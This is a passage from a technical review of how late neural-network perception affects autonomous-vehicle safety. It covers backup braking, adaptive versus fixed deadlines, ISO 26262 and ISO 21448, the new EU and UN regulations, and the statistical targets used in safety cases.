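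With the pedestrian 15 m ahead, the limit is 0.21 seconds. A backup that is already running would slightly exceed it, since 0.14 seconds of latency and 0.1 seconds of brake lag add up to 0.24 seconds. The backup should therefore run constantly and be allowed to brake without waiting for the network.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a command still lets the car complete its route, but this check doesn't help when a detection is late.

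### Slowing down and stopping

If results stay late for minutes, as they can when the chip is hot, reusing old ones does not solve the problem. Slowing down gives the car more time for every later decision. The table shows the highest speed from which a car can stop when braking at 8 m/s².

| Time before braking begins | Obstacle detected at 20 m | Obstacle detected at 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 54 km/h | 110 km/h |
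| 0.8 s | 45 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 1.6 s | 33 km/h | 83 km/h |

A car that takes twice as long to react needs to slow by only about 10 km/h in either case. This is a small loss compared with stopping, and it preserves every function, including lane keeping and traffic-light detection. But at a gentle 3 m/s², the car takes 0.8 seconds to slow from 54 to 45 km/h, so slowing down doesn't help a pedestrian who has already stepped out.

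The strongest response is a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in lane or pulling over. In D3, the policy can trigger one after several missed deadlines, or if the policy itself is late. Stopping in lane requires little new perception. At 30 m/s, a five-second trajectory is 150 m long, which is just enough for the car to stop along it at 3 m/s². But the stop takes ten seconds, during which a car without a working backup won't react to anything that enters its path. The car also ends up stationary on a motorway. Pulling over leaves it in a better place, but requires a reliable view of the next lane, which the car may no longer have.

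### Fixed or adaptive deadlines

One argument for a fixed deadline is that engineers can prove the system will meet it. The RSS safe gap requires a single upper bound on reaction time, and a scheduler can guarantee that bound only if the tasks it will run are known in advance. Each additional mode needs its own analysis, as does each transition between modes. Not all the combinations could be tested in D3, a single research system. An adaptive car also changes its software when an error would be most dangerous, and may be running its least accurate detector when a child is in the road. A car with a fixed design can handle hard scenes by driving more slowly, which worked in both of D3's scenarios.

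Supporters of adaptive deadlines can reply that no single deadline suits every scene. In the motorway example alone, the time available before braking ranged from almost nothing to more than two seconds. A deadline short enough for the worst scene forces the car to use a weak detector in every scene. Reserving time for the slowest run is also wasteful. In recorded data from Apollo, Gog and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile response time of perception was 3.3 times the average. A timing guarantee is also worth little if the car collides more often, and their worst-case schedule had three times as many collisions as the adaptive one.

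That last comparison is weaker evidence against fixed deadlines than it seems, because the best fixed deadline came much closer. Still, the pedestrian and the traffic jam are a problem for any single setting, and slowing down everywhere has its own drawbacks.

Adaptive deadlines have a weakness that a better scheduler won't fix. The policy sets the deadline based on the positions of other road users, which it gets from the perception system that may be late. While the pedestrian is behind the truck, the road appears empty, so the policy has no reason to shorten the deadline. The car may therefore be running its slow detector when the pedestrian steps out, and the policy can shorten the deadline only after that detector has finished. At 13 m/s, the car covers 5.2 m of the available 20 m during a 400 ms response. This may be why D3 hit the pedestrian at 8.7 m/s in that test, faster than with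 a fixed deadline of 200 ms.

ERDOS can set a fixed deadline for the policy and trigger the backup mode if the policy misses it. This protects against a slow policy, but not against one that finishes on time using an old or incomplete list of objects. Zhuyi's limits for each camera have the same weakness, since they are based only on road users that the car has already detected.

A safer policy would lengthen the deadline only on the basis of information that doesn't come from the late network. It could use the car's speed, the crossings and junctions on a map, and LiDAR measurements of how much of the street a parked truck hides. Where the view is blocked, the policy should set the deadline as if somebody were about to step out. A separate braking channel with a fixed deadline could cover the cases this policy gets wrong.

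## How safety standards and safety cases treat missed deadlines

A carmaker that adds a separate braking channel still has to show that the channel acts soon enough. Most carmakers base this argument on ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. Its method starts with a hazard, such as the car detecting a pedestrian too late, and works down to requirements for individual parts, including time limits.

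### Rating the hazard

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the standard's hazard analysis to five weaknesses of neural networks in camera perception. One weakness is that the networks need a large amount of computation, which creates the hazard that perception responds late and the car fails to brake or steer in time.

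ISO 26262 rates each hazard for severity (up to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure (up to E4, a situation the car is in very often) and controllability (up to C3, where hardly anyone could prevent the harm). Pavlitska and colleagues rate late perception C3 because no driver could take over in time. The other two ratings depend on where the car drives. In a city, severity is S3 because being hit at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian, and exposure is E4 because the car is near pedestrians on almost every trip. These ratings give ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. For a car that drives only on motorways, where pedestrians are rare, an exposure of E2 would lower the result to ASIL B.

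Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings come from their own judgement, without accident data or a panel of experts. Their paper also includes a security analysis of what an attacker could do. In it, they rate late perception output as a low risk that a developer can accept and monitor, because they see it mainly as an internal problem that is hard to exploit. They rate an attacker slowing perception with flickering lights as a medium risk.

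The hazard analysis ends with a safety goal, in this case to deliver perception information "within safety-critical deadlines". The goal doesn't specify how long those deadlines are, so the developer has to work that out.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

The number usually comes from the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes it as the time within which the car must have reached a safe state. ISO 26262 divides the handling of a fault into two parts, which together must fit within the interval:

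fault detection time + fault reaction time ≤ FTTI

Suppose the GPU stalls just as a pedestrian becomes visible 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The practical FTTI is then 0.57 seconds, from the stopping formula. The LiDAR backup takes 0.14 seconds to start and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, which leaves 0.33 seconds to detect the stall. The last column assumes a perception result is due every 100 ms.

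| Scene | FTTI | Reaction | Left for detection | Missed results the monitor can wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, pedestrian at 20 m | 0.57 s | 0.24 s | 0.33 s | 3 |
| 50 km/h, pedestrian at 15 m | 0.21 s | 0.24 s | None | None |
| 30 km/h, pedestrian at 15 m | 1.28 s | 0.24 s | 1.04 s | 10 |

The computer and the fault are the same in all three rows, but the FTTI varies by a factor of six. Developers normally give a safety goal a single FTTI, so they have to use the shortest one among the situations the car may encounter. In the second row, no monitor is fast enough. Slowing the car to 46 km/h would give the monitor enough time, provided it acts on the first missed result.

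A monitor that checks for wrong results must also be fast. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider a perception module that runs at 10 frames a second and repeatedly misses an object. If the monitor detects the error too late, even full braking may not prevent a collision. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 m in the time a monitor takes to process three frames.

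Checks can also slow the network they protect. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) uses 33 ms per frame as the limit for a car and 25.5 ms as the inference time of the detector YOLOv5. That leaves 7.5 ms per frame for any protection against computing errors, and a check that takes longer would make the system miss its deadline.

### Timing faults and freedom from interference

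ISO 26262 lists typical timing faults in software. A task may block, deadlock with another task, get the wrong share of processor time, or lose synchronization with related tasks. The standard also treats late or lost messages as faults.

Another program often causes a missed deadline. ISO 26262 therefore requires "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one part must not spread to another and violate a safety requirement there. If a map update shares a GPU with the pedestrian detector, the developer must either develop the map update as strictly as the detector or show that it can't delay the detector.

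It is hard to prove that programs are isolated from each other on chips where they all share memory. In their pendulum and rover tests, Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor that reserves memory bandwidth for each side of the chip and divides the cache between them. Yano and Azumi propose giving the emergency stop the highest level of protection, perception and planning a middle level, and logging the lowest. Using a separate computer for each level would add weight and waste power, but ordinary Linux with ROS 2 isolates programs only partially. Yano and Azumi list proving isolation on such systems as an open problem.

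Isolation also determines how far a developer can lower the safety requirement on the neural network. Developing a large network to ASIL D is very difficult, but ISO 26262 allows a developer to split a requirement between two independent elements. A simple braking channel could meet the full ASIL D requirement, while the network follows ordinary quality management. If one overloaded memory bus can delay both, they aren't independent and the split is invalid. The program that switches between them must also meet ASIL D. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* sets this requirement for its switching logic, which must also complete the switch within the FTTI.

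### What a watchdog can miss

The simplest watchdog is a hardware timer that a program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts it or triggers a backup. AUTOSAR, an industry standard for car software, adds checks that can test whether a task runs often enough, reaches its next checkpoint on time and passes its checkpoints in the right order.

A task can pass all these checks while processing old images, for example images that have waited in a queue like the one in R-TOD. A deadline monitor should therefore compare the time at which a command takes effect with the capture time of the image used to compute it. This works only if the camera and the monitor have synchronised clocks.

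A monitor can also look for delays before the deadline. Yano and Azumi describe methods that compare a job's progress with intermediate thresholds. For example, if a network with a 100 ms deadline has normally finished half its layers by 45 ms, the monitor could raise an alarm when it hasn't done so by 60 ms. The backup then starts 40 ms sooner, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 m. An earlier threshold would save more time but cause more false alarms.

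### A fault or a limit of the design

ISO 26262 covers a late result only if a malfunction caused it. A result that is late even though every part works as intended falls under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, similarly distinguishes "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards without a fault, such as a missed detection.

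| Why the pedestrian is detected late | Standard that mainly applies |
|---|---|
| A hardware error makes the GPU hang | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error lets a map update block the detector | ISO 26262 |
| The cooling fan fails and the chip slows down | ISO 26262 |
| The fan works, but the cooling is too weak for a hot day | ISO 21448 |
| The detector needs three frames to confirm an object | ISO 21448 |
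| A crowded crossing gives the network more work than usual | Depends on the specification |

In the last row, suppose the detector takes 140 ms at the crossing. If its specification requires a result within 100 ms in any scene, the detector has violated a requirement, which is a fault. If the specification requires this only for scenes with up to 30 objects and the crossing has 60, the pedestrian is in the same danger, but the detector has met its specification and the specification is inadequate.

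The classification affects what evidence the developer must collect. ISO 26262 calls for fault analysis, strict development and safety mechanisms. ISO 21448 calls for a search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a design weakness, and for evidence that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered. A crowded crossing is a triggering condition for late results. If separate teams apply the two standards, each may assume the other is handling late results, so it would be sensible to analyse them once and use the analysis for both standards.

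### Standards for AI and autonomous products

ISO 26262 deals with timing in general but doesn't mention neural networks. Two newer documents deal with them more directly: ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. Pavlitska and colleagues checked nine standards and laws against a list of five weaknesses of neural networks. They found that only these two cover the heavy computation that leads to late results.

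ISO/PAS 8800 recommends measures including redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). Redundancy can help with late results, but data augmentation doesn't make a network faster. UL 4600 centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The standard explicitly mentions non-deterministic behaviour and requires developers to justify their claims rigorously.

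None of the four standards sets a latency figure for perception. This is reasonable, since the right figure depends on speed, braking and visibility, but it means an assessor has to judge how developers derived their own figure.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of two documents with different legal effects. Global Technical Regulation 26 doesn't bind anyone directly. Countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. UN Regulation 185 covers vehicle approval. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member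 countries on 30 July with a six-month period for objections, so it wasn't yet in force in early December.

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor their vehicles after sale and equip them to record safety-relevant data. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules depend more on these processes and on the safety case than on strict pass or fail tests, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise found that the draft didn't prescribe a single performance measure.

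None of these accounts mentions a latency limit for perception. Late results would instead come up in the safety case and in the description of how the system handles failures. Under a June 2026 proposal to amend the text, that description would cover fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of automated functions.

China is turning the global rules into a mandatory national standard. The standard will add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reported that by late June the standard had been drafted and was going through approval.

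### A tenth of a second in EU law

The EU regulation comes closest to setting a latency figure. When another vehicle cuts in, a fully automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) is above

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the car's deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the time the car needs to start emergency braking, and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds). The regulation assumes ρ is 0.1 seconds. This is the same stopping formula as before, with a total allowance of 0.25 seconds before full braking.

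The 0.1 seconds is an assumption within the test, and the regulation doesn't limit latency as such. A developer can compensate for slower computing with stronger brakes:

| Difference in speed | Required TTC | Time to start braking at 6 m/s² | Time to start braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 0.10 s | 0.27 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 0.10 s | 0.45 s |

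The TTC also counts only from the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, and the rule applies only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A chain as slow as the Honda computer's, at 296 ms, could use the time before the count starts to predict the cut-in and prepare to brake. Manufacturers may also use different parameters if they document them and support them with data from vehicles in service.

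The rules for pedestrians don't specify a response time. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could satisfy the rule and still hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h. If the pedestrian appears 15 m ahead of that car, braking at 8 m/s² must take effect within 0.52 seconds to satisfy the rule and within 0.21 seconds to avoid the collision.

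The regulation requires the car to diagnose its own faults and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It also lists events that the car must record, including the start of emergency operation and any failure of the driving system. Missed deadlines aren't on the list. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second, so investigators couldn't use the record to tell whether a car responded in 100 or 600 ms.

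These figures come from the 2022 text, which the Commission amended in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) describes new provisions for automated valet parking and the end of a limit on how many such vehicles manufacturers can have approved. A developer should check the figures against the consolidated version of 24 March.

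### What a 99.9% target allows

Since the standards leave the deadline to the developer, a safety case may contain a target such as "perception meets its deadline in 99.9% of frames". At 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, this target allows 36 misses an hour.

If misses are independent, the chance that three given consecutive frames are all late is 0.001³, or one in a billion. That happens about 0.00004 times an hour, or once in 28,000 hours. If each miss instead makes the next one 50% likely, with the same 36 misses an hour, three in a row occur 36 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9 times an hour. This counts a run of four misses twice, and there are 4.5 separate runs of three or more an hour. The car meets its 99.9% target in both cases, although three consecutive misses are 250,000 times as common in the second.

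Suppose that a pedestrian steps out at a critical distance once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and that the car hits them if the next three results are all late. The car would hit a pedestrian once in a trillion hours if misses were independent, but once in four million hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, under the 50% rule.

The EU regulation mentions 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, from all causes, as a possible criterion for approval. If one in ten of these collisions were fatal, late results alone would cause deaths at a quarter of that rate. If missed deadlines were also ten times as common in the crowded streets where people step into the road, the death rate from late results there would be two and a half times the criterion.

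The 50% figure is only an illustration, but it is clearly wrong to assume that misses are independent. The Pony.ai cars had runs of more than 100 late scans, and a hot chip can produce late results for minutes. A timing requirement should therefore limit the pattern of misses as well as their rate, for example by allowing at most two misses in any ten frames.

### A sample safety argument

The next table outlines a safety argument for late pedestrian detection. It assumes a car that drives at up to 50 km/h on dry streets where a pedestrian becomes visible at least 20 m ahead. The top-level claim is that a late perception result will not make the car hit someone it could otherwise have avoided.

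| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The computer has 0.47 s to command braking | Stopping formula, brake tests, survey of sight lines | Pedestrians may appear at less than 20 m, and roads may be slippery |
| Perception is rarely late, and never for long | Long tests on a hot, fully loaded production computer | Real traffic may be busier than the tests |
| A monitor detects a late result within 0.33 s | Tests that deliberately stall the network | The monitor may depend on the same clock or chip |
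| The LiDAR backup commands braking within a further 0.14 s | Worst-case analysis of a small program, track tests | The backup may miss a moving pedestrian or brake for no reason |
| The maker notices if lateness increases after sale | Age of the data behind each command, recorded across the fleet | The cars are already on the road when the problem appears |

The first claim is the most fragile because every later time limit depends on it. If a pedestrian can appear at 15 m, even the LiDAR backup is too slow, and no improvement to the monitor or the network would fix the argument. The developer would have to lower the car's speed on streets with parked vehicles.

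Shared causes are another weak point because they can defeat several claims at once. The example above had 4.5 runs of late results per hour. If the backup is independently late one time in 10,000, both channels are late together about once every 2,200 hours. If one run in 100 also delays the backup, perhaps because both channels use the same memory, they are late together about once every 22 hours. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates needs evidence that the failures are independent, such as tests that overload the memory while both channels run.

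The LiDAR backup also has a gap unrelated to timing. The Perception Simplex proof doesn't cover crossing pedestrians, so the developer would need a new proof or many tests with people crossing.

Monitoring cars in service can reveal a mistake in the earlier claims, but this helps only if the maker has decided in advance how to respond. For example, the safety case could require cars to drive more slowly once any car in the fleet records more than three late results in a row.

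### Can statistics replace a proven worst case?

The second claim in the table depends on measurements, because nobody can prove a tight worst-case latency bound for a large network on a GPU. Whether measurements are good enough for a safety case is disputed.

Yano and Azumi think a fixed worst-case execution time is too pessimistic for driving software. They favour probabilistic bounds because a developer can match the chance of exceeding such a bound to the failure rate the safety goal allows.

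Safety engineering already accepts that chips will occasionally fail. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector* cites a limit of 10 failures per billion hours from ISO 26262. It therefore seems odd to demand that software never miss a deadline. Insisting on a guarantee that it will meet every deadline can also push a developer towards a weaker detector.

The comparison with chips is flawed, though, because the limit of 10 failures applies to random hardware failures. These have causes such as wear and radiation, and engineers can estimate their rates from data on many identical parts. ISO 26262 sets no such limit for software, because software faults are systematic, meaning they occur whenever the conditions for them do.

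Much lateness is systematic in this sense. The formula that Pham and colleagues fitted to Apollo gives a processing time of about 148 ms for a scene with 60 detections. A car that passes a crowded school gate every morning may process frames late there every time, even if only 0.1% of all its frames are late. Yano and Azumi favour probabilities, but they argue that a scene largely determines the work it causes, so a timing model should calculate that work from the scene and use probability only for the remaining variation.

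Rare events also take a long time to measure. If a test of N hours produces no failures, the true rate is below 3/N per hour with 95% confidence, provided failures are independent and conditions don't change. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years without a failure. A software update that changes the timing would mean starting the test again.

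More frequent events are easier to test for. Ten computers on a test bench could show in less than two weeks that runs of three late results occur less than once in 1,000 hours, provided no such run occurred during the test. The result would apply only to the scenes and temperatures tested.

For the large network, statistical evidence of its timing is probably good enough if something else guarantees a safe response when it is late. Yano and Azumi similarly want the car to detect missed deadlines early and to guarantee that the minimal risk manoeuvre can run. That guarantee still needs a proven worst-case latency, which is easier to establish for the monitor and the backup because they can be small programs on their own processor.

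The statistics still matter in such a design because they show how often the backup is needed. With 4.5 runs of late results an hour, a backup that braked hard each time would soon cause rear-end collisions, even if it met all its own deadlines.
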